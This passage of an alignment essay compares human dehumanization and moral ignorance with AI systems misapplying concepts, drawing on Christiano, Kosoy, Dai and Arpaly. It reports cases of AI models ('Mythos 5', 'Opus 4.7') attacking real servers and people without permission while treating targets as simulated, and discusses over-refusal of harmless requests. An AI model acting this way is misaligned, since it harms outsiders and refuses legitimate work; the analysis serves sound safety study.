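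In *Less Than Human* (2011) and later books, the philosopher David Livingstone Smith argues that people tend to believe every kind of creature has a hidden essence that makes it what it is, so they can think that someone who looks human is really something lower. Nazi propaganda called Jews subhuman, and propagandists in Rwanda called Tutsis cockroaches before and during the genocide of 1994. Smith thinks people sometimes mean such words literally, and that thinking this way weakens their inhibitions against killing.

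Kate Manne, also a philosopher, argues in *Down Girl* (2017) that people can be cruel to others *because* they see them as human. Only a human can be a rival, a traitor or an insubordinate wife. One of Manne's examples is Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in California in 2014 after writing at length about how he resented women for denying him love and sex. Rodger plainly thought that women had minds and preferences of their own, and hated them for preferring other men.

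The psychologist Harriet Over raises similar doubts in *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021). People compare their friends and allies to animals too, so an animal comparison doesn't show that the speaker considers someone less than human. Propagandists also accuse their targets of crimes and conspiracies, which rats and cockroaches can't commit. Perpetrators who try to humiliate their victims presumably think the victims can feel shame.

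In later work, Smith replies that perpetrators may represent their victims as human and subhuman at the same time, and find them monstrous because of the contradiction. This would explain why the same propaganda describes people as both vermin and masterminds. However, it also makes the theory harder to test, because evidence that perpetrators recognised their victims' humanity no longer counts against it.

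If Smith is right, some atrocities depend on misapplying the concept of a person, much as Mythos 5's attacks seemed to depend on classifying people as simulated. A machine that copied human concepts might copy this weakness, but one that kept classifying people correctly under pressure might be safer than a person. If Manne and Over are right, correct classification gives much less protection, because a machine could recognise everyone as human and still harm those it saw as obstacles or enemies. Both explanations could be true, either for different perpetrators or for the same perpetrator at different times.

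### A wrong without a name

People may also fail to recognise a wrong because nobody has a concept for it. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls one form of this *hermeneutical injustice*, in which a gap in a society's shared concepts leaves some people unable to make sense of an important part of their experience, or to explain it to others.

Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor repeatedly molested her, and the stress made her ill. She eventually left her job and applied for unemployment benefits. When an official asked why she had left, Wood didn't know how to describe what had happened and gave personal reasons, so her claim failed. She later met other women with similar experiences, and together they settled on the term "sexual harassment".

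The professor also lacked this concept, but the gap hardly hurt him and may even have protected him. Fricker argues that such gaps are unjust because they tend to affect people who have little influence over the concepts everyone uses.

A machine whose concepts exactly matched those of most Americans in 1970 would have had the same gap, and would still have scored perfectly on a test of human-likeness. Tests that average people's answers have the same weakness today. Wynn and colleagues averaged scores from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and caution that these don't represent all perspectives. If only a few participants recognise a wrong, their answers will have little effect on the average.

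Concepts also differ between cultures. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the AI researcher Been Kim describes the Korean concept of *jeong*, an affection that is stronger than liking, weaker than love and never romantic, and that only grows with time. Kim would have to explain a good deal of Korean culture before an outsider could really understand *jeong*. She compares this to the gap between people and machines. A machine that learned from several cultures might have concepts that no single person has, and some of its differences from the average human would then be improvements.

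### An emulated brain and a language model

One way to get fully human concepts would be to build a *whole brain emulation*, a computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain in enough detail to think as that person does. Nobody has built one of a human. An accurate emulation would have the person's concepts, but also their prejudices, blind spots and tendency toward motivated reasoning.

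People at least have long experience of guarding against these faults. Judges step aside from cases that involve their relatives, and scientists running drug trials don't tell patients or doctors who received the real drug. An emulation could still surprise us, because it would live in conditions that no person has experienced. For example, it might have to decide whether its consent to an experiment also binds a copy of itself. This is Sotala's problem of the new dimension again, but the emulation would at least approach it with human values and a human sense of what matters.

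A language model learns from what people write, so it can pick up many of their faults. It can also have faults that come from how it learns. No emulation of a person exists to compare it with, so the evidence comes from comparing models with living people.

The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers. Rane and colleagues note that changing a few pixels can make a classifier mislabel a picture, even though people can't see any difference. People could never have found this fault by looking at the pictures, and human psychology gave them no reason to check for it. Mancoridis and colleagues found that language models can define a concept correctly and then misapply it, which may be another example, though students do this too. The differences in animacy and emotion that Hong and colleagues measured are weaker evidence, because nobody has shown that they cause harmful mistakes.

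The many similarities between models and people are evidence against a very large difference in their concepts. Carlsmith adds that models learn human ideas such as honesty and harmlessness very early in training, which makes it more likely that these ideas also shape their motives. Researchers who look inside models often find concepts that people can understand. But as Carlsmith acknowledges, this evidence has a strong selection effect, since researchers can most easily find and name the concepts they already have. Tests of behaviour have the same problem, because they only reveal the faults that somebody thought to test for.

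An auditor checking an emulated hospital administrator would know to look at how it treats poor patients, foreigners and people who complain. Those checks are worth running on a language model too, but they wouldn't have led anyone to test for the mistake Mythos 5 made. It decided that a software maintainer was a planted character because his project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant.

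## When does a misapplied concept count as a failure of values?

Mythos 5 may have believed that a software maintainer was a planted character because it reasoned badly, or because the belief let the attack continue. Alignment researchers were arguing about how to classify such errors years before this one occurred. Much of the argument concerned Christiano's definition of alignment as trying to do what the operator wants.

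### Being wrong about what someone wants

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, asked how to distinguish a system that is wrong about what a user wants from one that is pursuing something else. Her example was an inverse reinforcement learning system that starts from a bad assumption about how people act and infers an entirely wrong reward function from their behaviour. One can describe the system either as trying to do what the user wants and being mistaken, or as skilfully pursuing a goal the user never had. The program is the same under both descriptions, so Kosoy concluded that intent alignment depends on how people interpret an algorithm as well as on the algorithm itself.

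Rohin Shah accepted this, but thought that an interpretation can still be good evidence about whether a system is safe. Shah thought the system in Kosoy's example is not intent aligned, though the case is fuzzy. Shah found it clearer that the system is not *corrigible*, which means roughly that it doesn't support people's attempts to correct it.

Wei Dai raised the same difficulty with an example about the concept of a person. A powerful AI might simulate people in enough detail that the simulations suffer, which alignment researchers call *mindcrime*. Suppose an AI generally infers its user's wishes well but fails to infer that the user objects to mindcrime. Christiano thought this AI could still be aligned, because it is trying to do what the user wants but makes a moral error. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is not aligned, because it keeps the plot secret to stop the user from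 objecting.

Dai replied that some errors about values must be serious enough that we would no longer say the AI is trying to do what we want, but couldn't tell which. Christiano had no precise answer and suspected there may be no sharp line. No AI will know everything about our preferences, so any realistic definition has to tolerate some moral mistakes.

Christiano's contrast is a useful clue because a system that hides an action probably recognises that its operator would object. But openness is weak evidence of good values, since the hospital agent would record the frightened woman's new appointment in plain view.

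### What gets filed under competence

Dai's main complaint was about priorities, because treating every moral error as a matter of competence puts some problems in that category that Dai considers as urgent as bad motives. A well-meaning AI could accidentally damage people's values, for example by inventing entertainment they can't resist or by sincerely making a persuasive but wrong moral argument. Christiano agreed that such problems are real but thought they deserved about a tenth as many researchers as the problem of motives. He also conceded that people shouldn't use a definition to decide which research matters most.

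Shah expected a well-motivated AI to realise easily that it should help us understand our values and, until we do, avoid irreversible, high-impact actions. Dai also asked how the AI could recognise those actions without already knowing what we value. We worry about irreversible actions when they destroy something we value, but not when they only scatter heat, as boiling a kettle does.

Dai gave the example of a negative utilitarian, someone who cares only about reducing suffering. This person might think that colonising space would cause enormous suffering, and that every resource should go towards preventing it. To them, spending money on anything else would be an irreversible, high-impact mistake. An AI that is slightly unsure of our values can avoid whatever looks irreversible under any plausible version of them, but an AI that is very unsure would have to avoid almost everything.

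Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied that an AI can measure impact without knowing our values. It can check how much an action would change its ability to achieve a range of other goals, even simple or random ones, and avoid actions that would change it a lot. Turner reported experiments in which this produced the desired behaviour. The method might well stop an agent from closing a hospital ward, but it would probably not stop the hospital agent from frightening a patient, because the patient's three weeks of dread would hardly change what a scheduling program can achieve.

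Shah's answer was that the AI only has to predict which actions people would find crazy, and ask before taking them. Most employees know roughly when to check with a manager. Shah's answer is plausible, but "crazy from a human perspective" is itself a concept that an AI could misapply. To be cautious in the right places, an agent needs some understanding of our values, even if it doesn't share them.

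### Why keep the split?

Anyone repairing a system has good reason to separate competence from values. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* gives the example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may have aimed badly, or it may have learned to shoot people who wear hats because all the soldiers in its training data wore them and the civilians didn't. Improving its aim would make the drone safer in the first case but more dangerous in the second.

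The essay calls the hat-shooting drone misaligned, although one could also say that the drone misapplies the concept of a soldier. A reader objected that, without a clearer definition of misalignment, any departure from ideal behaviour could count. The reader thought researchers began studying misalignment because machines posed a new risk of behaving as if they were hostile.

Shah also defended working on motives first, even if good motives don't prevent every disaster. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin 21 times, and you have to report whether heads or tails came up more often. You can easily build a machine that has a 1% chance of misreading each toss. A perfect machine is much harder to build, and you have a 50% chance of finishing it in time. If the easy machine's errors are independent, it gives the right answer about 97% of the time, because one misread toss seldom changes the majority.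 Trying to build the perfect machine gives you the right answer 75% of the time, if you guess when you don't finish. Kosoy and Dai doubt that an AI's mistakes about our values would matter so little.

The best reason to expect mistakes to be recoverable is that a well-motivated agent should want people to correct it. Shah compared intent alignment to an *assistance game*, a mathematical model in which a machine starts out unsure what a person wants and learns by interacting with them. An agent that wants to help has reason to track what it doesn't know about people's wishes and to learn more. Slightly flawed motives might even improve over time, because an agent that mostly wants to help would also want people to fix the flaw.

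### An agent that doesn't know it needs correcting

Christiano described how an aligned agent decides whether to ask a question. It weighs how important the decision is, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. In a simple version, it asks when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that its current plan is a mistake, L is how bad the mistake would be, and c is the cost of interrupting someone.

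Suppose the hospital agent loses 1 point for interrupting a nurse, and would lose 100 points for causing three weeks of dread if the hospital counts dread as harm. If the agent puts the chance of that at 5%, its expected loss from not asking is 5 points, so it asks. Any chance above 1% would be enough. This supports Shah, since even an agent with a badly mistaken concept of harm would ask if it were slightly unsure of that concept.

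But the agent has to be unsure about the concept itself. If it is certain that only bodily injury is harm, it calculates an expected loss of 0 and doesn't ask, even if it predicts the woman's fear in detail. The man without a name is worse off, because the agent's concept of a person determines whose losses it counts. Learning more about the bleeding in his brain would not give the agent a reason to ask about him.

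The agent needs to identify which of its concepts are doubtful and which errors would be serious, a point close to Dai's objection about caution. If developers trained it to doubt all its concepts equally, with a 2% doubt and 100 points at stake in every decision, it would ask about every decision, and a hospital that makes hundreds of scheduling changes a day would switch it off.

Kosoy described a more extreme case, in which an AI named Alpha comes to believe that it is in a simulation run by a hostile AI. In that simulated world, the user would approve an irreversible action that would be catastrophic in the real one. Alpha may sincerely try to predict what the user would say and get it wrong. Shah thought this was possible in theory but would be quite surprising in an AI trained to be corrigible. Shah also wondered whether early advanced AIs would think about simulations at all. Mythos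 5 has since done so, without a hostile AI persuading it.

Kosoy would prefer to specify how the AI learns, state some assumptions about the world, and prove mathematically that under those assumptions its mistakes can't do too much damage. Shah doubted that anyone could list the right assumptions. For example, engineers who had never heard of resonance might prove a bridge safe with a model that left it out. Kosoy answered that resonance follows from the ordinary equations of motion, so a good theory can reveal dangers that its users never considered. This is a fair point about bridges, but a proof about an AI would need a formal definition of loss, and a faulty concept of harm could enter there.

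The defence is stronger if the agent only has to *accept* correction. If a doctor explains that the woman's dread matters, an agent that wants to avoid whatever the hospital counts as harm should apply the lesson to other frightened patients too. An agent that only wants to avoid bodily injury might obey the doctor in this one case and change nothing else. Their responses to the correction show a difference in values that wasn't visible in their earlier behaviour.

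Somebody still has to notice the mistake, and few hospitals would search as hard for a case involving a frightened patient as Anthropic did for security exercises that had gone wrong. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from models that had internet access. It found them only in August 2026, and they included a break-in from January. The company later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

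### Huckleberry Finn and the extremist

Christiano's definition depends on what an agent thinks it is doing. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly judges people by whether they respond to what actually makes an act right or wrong. The two approaches can lead to very different judgments of someone who misapplies a concept.

Ron, one of Arpaly's examples, is a Jewish extremist who believes that killing people is generally permissible but that killing Jews is wrong. He would like to kill Tamara but doesn't, because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. Ron is trying to do "what is right" on the *de dicto* reading that Christiano uses for an operator's wishes, and he succeeds. Arpaly gives him no credit, because Tamara's ethnicity isn't what makes killing her wrong.

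Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, is almost the reverse case. He helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner. Huck decides to turn Jim in because he thinks it is right, but when he gets the chance, he can't. He concludes that he is weak and bad. On Arpaly's reading, weeks in Jim's company have led Huck to perceive him as a person, although Huck has never put this into words. If that is why he can't betray Jim, he acts for a good moral reason without knowing it.

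Language models often define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Huckleberry Finn, by contrast, has a terrible theory of who counts as a person but applies the concept well.

Arpaly and the philosopher Timothy Schroeder later built a general account on this idea. According to Hurka's *Many Faces of Virtue* (2014), they define good will as wanting the right or the good for its own sake, "correctly conceptualized". They also allow for *partial* good will, in which someone wants some of the things that make acts right but not others.

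This account distinguishes two of the hospital agent's faults. If the agent wants to prevent bodily injury for its own sake but doesn't care about dread, it has partial good will, because bodily injury is worth preventing. Its concern for the people named in its records is more like Ron's concern for Tamara. Even when it treats a registered patient well, it may be doing so for the wrong reason, because being in a database isn't what makes someone's injuries matter.

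The agent might instead care about people and use the records only to find them. Overlooking the unnamed man is then a failure of competence, because the agent has the right concern but a poor method. So a misapplied concept counts as a failure of values when it is part of what the system wants for its own sake, and as a failure of competence when the system only uses it to find what it wants.

Arpaly and Schroeder also argue that wanting something is a state of the brain's reward system. It is unclear how this theory would apply to a language model after training. Hurka thinks their claims about virtue are partly independent of the theory, so those claims can still apply to values in the looser sense of what a system is disposed to bring about.

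### Objections to this account of good will

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett reads Huck differently, as a soft-hearted boy who can't bear to see a man in chains. Arpaly agrees that Huck would deserve no moral praise if his reluctance to betray Jim were just a reflex, like the human weakness for animals with big eyes. To support her own reading, she points out that Huck apologises to Jim, which his society would have found unthinkable. Huck's refusal to betray Jim fits both readings, so how he treats Jim the rest of the time is better evidence. Likewise, how a machine usually behaves is better evidence of its values than a single right action.

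"Correctly conceptualized" is also a problem because, as Hurka notes, moral theories disagree about which property makes an act right. If happiness is what ultimately matters, someone with good will wants people to be happy, but the right concept is different if respect for persons matters most. A developer can't fully apply the account without taking a side in ethics, though hardly any theory holds that the property that matters is being listed in a database.

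Clancy (2017), in *What Counts as Desiring the Actual Good?*, accepts the general approach but finds its verdicts ambiguous, because an act usually has several features that make it right or wrong, and a person may have the proper attitude to only some of them. When the hospital agent moves the woman's appointment, it may care about the patient who gets her slot but be indifferent to the woman's fear. The verdict then depends on which attitude one evaluates. Clancy proposes a procedure for choosing the relevant features, which implies that many seemingly well-meaning people are morally vicious. Clancy also argues for extending the account to people who treat irrelevant considerations as moral reasons, and counts them as vicious too. The extended account would cover both Ron and an agent that values database entries.

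Arpaly concedes that good instincts are not enough. Huck would be a better person with better beliefs, and some actions, such as voting for the right candidate, are hard to get right without careful moral reasoning. This matters more for an AI that often faces new situations, where instincts formed in past ones may be a poor guide.

### Does moral ignorance excuse?

Some people fail to respond to a moral reason because they don't see it. Arpaly describes a mother who runs her adult son's life and can't understand the concept of paternalism, however often people explain it. Others see the reason but aren't moved enough by it. Mary, for example, knows she should return a friend's book as she promised, but she doesn't because it is freezing outside.

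Arpaly admits that a lack of competence and a flaw in values are hard to tell apart and often occur together. Couples argue about whether one of them doesn't see the dust or doesn't care about it. People also notice more of what they care about, as a bird-lover notices a bird on the roof. A flaw in values can therefore cause a lack of competence, because someone who cares little about other people's feelings will tend to become worse at recognising them.

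Philosophers disagree about how far ignorance excuses a wrong. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle. Most people would excuse her unless she had skipped a check. Gideon Rosen argues that ignorance about morality works the same way. An ancient slaveholder may have lived in a society where nobody questioned slavery. If he did nothing wrong in forming his beliefs, Rosen thinks it is unfair to blame him for acting on them.

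Rosen argues that people are to blame for what they do out of ignorance only if they are to blame for being ignorant. That requires an earlier failure, such as ignoring an obvious warning. If they committed that failure out of ignorance too, the same test applies to it. Blame therefore requires that they knowingly did wrong at some point, and Rosen thinks we can rarely be confident that they did.

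Elizabeth Harman rejects the comparison between moral and factual ignorance. The slaveholder knows that his slaves suffer and acts as he does anyway. His false belief that this is permissible doesn't show that he cares about them as he should, and may itself be part of not caring, whereas the nurse's mistake is compatible with caring about her patient. Clancy's conclusions are closer to Harman's, since Clancy holds that people are often blameworthy for taking the wrong side on moral questions such as the status of animals.

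Developers can use these arguments to ask what a machine's ignorance reveals about its values, without deciding whether the machine deserves blame. If a false entry led the hospital agent to expect no distress, the agent is like the nurse. If the agent expected the distress and didn't count it, Harman's view suggests a defect in what the agent cares about, while Rosen's view directs attention to how the agent acquired the concept.

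Mythos 5's belief that its targets were simulated was a mistake of fact, which normally excuses a wrong action more easily than a moral mistake does. But Rosen's method of tracing ignorance back to its source weakens the excuse, because the model admitted doubts when researchers questioned it about the early stages, and it never properly checked whether the targets were real.

Motives can also be mixed. Arpaly discusses Hans Miklas, a character in a Klaus Mann novel, who joins the Nazi party partly because he wants social justice. Frustration and hatred also make him too willing to believe its propaganda. When the Nazis take power and injustice grows, he denounces them in public, which destroys him. His denunciation of the party once he learns the truth is the best evidence that part of him cared about justice all along.

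### Five tests for a misapplied concept

The following tests draw on these arguments and on the experiments with language models. The combination is new to this comparison, and nobody has validated the tests as a set.

1. Does the error vanish when someone supplies the missing fact? If so, the system probably lacked competence. Miklas passes this test, and so does an agent misled by a false record.
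2. Does the system classify the case correctly when someone asks about it separately? If so, it has the concept and fails to use it, though this doesn't explain why.
3. Do its errors all favour its task? Honest mistakes should sometimes get in the way of the task. Errors that only ever help suggest motivated reasoning.
4. Is the faulty concept part of what the system wants? If it is, as with a drone that aims at hats, the error belongs to its values.
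5. Does the error shrink as capability grows? Greater ability should reduce mistakes of competence, but it may make a system better at pursuing a wrong aim.

The table shows how the tests apply to four failures: refusals of harmless requests, formally correct but dangerous advice, Opus 4.7's attack on a real company, and Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders.

| Test | Over-refusal | Dangerous advice | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 |
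|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishes when someone supplies the fact? | Usually no fact is missing | Not always | Yes, if the fact is about permission | Rarely |
| Correct when asked separately? | Not measured | Not measured | Only when asked who gave permission | Often, but less as the attack continues |
| Errors all favour the task? | No | No sign of it | Yes, but any error would have | Mostly |
| Faulty concept part of what it wants? | Possibly | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |
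| Shrinks with capability? | Mostly | Partly | No clear trend | No |

Dangerous advice looks most like a failure of competence. Iranmanesh and colleagues trace it to training text, since the internet largely describes people who are free to act. A model trained on little text about life without that freedom may treat calling the police as an option for everyone. The mistake also has no obvious benefit for the model. But missing information can't explain the advice to the man in Iran, because he had stated the danger himself.

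To find out whether a model lacked a fact, researchers could tell it that the police detain undocumented children, then see whether it still advises the girl in Tehran to approach them. If the advice became safe, the model had lacked that fact. If the advice stayed the same, the model either didn't use the fact or gave it too little weight. Success would still be limited evidence of safety, because Iranmanesh and colleagues caution that a high score on their benchmark doesn't certify that a model is safe for the people the benchmark describes, and all the prompts are in English.

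Over-refusal doesn't seem to be a failure of values by the test of whether errors favour the task, since refusing to explain how to kill a frozen program defeats the user's task. It may still be one by the test of what the model wants. Training may have given the model an aversion to alarming words, so that it avoids them for their own sake even though they are only a crude substitute for harm. The hat-shooting drone has the same kind of flaw. A system can pass one of these tests and fail the other because a failure of values doesn't have to be self-serving.

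Over-refusal has fallen on older test sets, but either greater ability or different training could have reduced the errors, since new models usually have both. To use the capability test properly, researchers would have to compare models of different sizes that had received the same safety training.

The security company Sophos describes the incidents at Anthropic as an inability to tell authorised targets from unauthorised ones. For Opus 4.7, "inability" is too strong, because the model could make the distinction when asked but seldom thought to. One possible reason, suggested by Arpaly's example of the bird-lover, is that the model had too little concern for other people's property to wonder whose server it was. A narrow focus on the task could also keep a system that did care from wondering.

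The operator's note that stopped Opus 4.7 is an imperfect test because it contained an order as well as a fact. An agent that cared only about obeying its operator, or about not getting caught, would have stopped too. A better test would use a note containing only the fact that the organisers had no agreement with the company. If Opus 4.7 stopped after reading that, the lack of permission itself would have mattered to it.

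The results for Mythos 5 conflict the most. An explicit statement that its target was on the live internet stopped the original upload, but similarly explicit facts about the maintainer didn't stop the other attack. A single trial of the first test can therefore be misleading.

The AI's errors don't fully fit motivated reasoning, because it still said the maintainer was simulated when it had no attack to justify. Some of its error was therefore probably a fixed habit of belief.

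According to *SecurityWeek*'s "Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident", Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5's recklessness. Recklessness describes these mixed results well. A driver who speeds round a blind corner may not want to hit anyone and may honestly expect the road to be clear, but isn't concerned enough to slow down. Arpaly and Schroeder might call this partial good will, and correcting the driver's belief about one corner would not provide the missing concern.

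Researchers could measure how much convenience contributes to the mistake by reversing the incentive. Suppose Mythos 5's task were to report security flaws to real maintainers, and reports to simulated ones earned nothing. If it then classified the same maintainer as real, its judgement depended on the reward. If it still classified the maintainer as simulated and gave up the reward, the mistake would look much more like a failure of competence.
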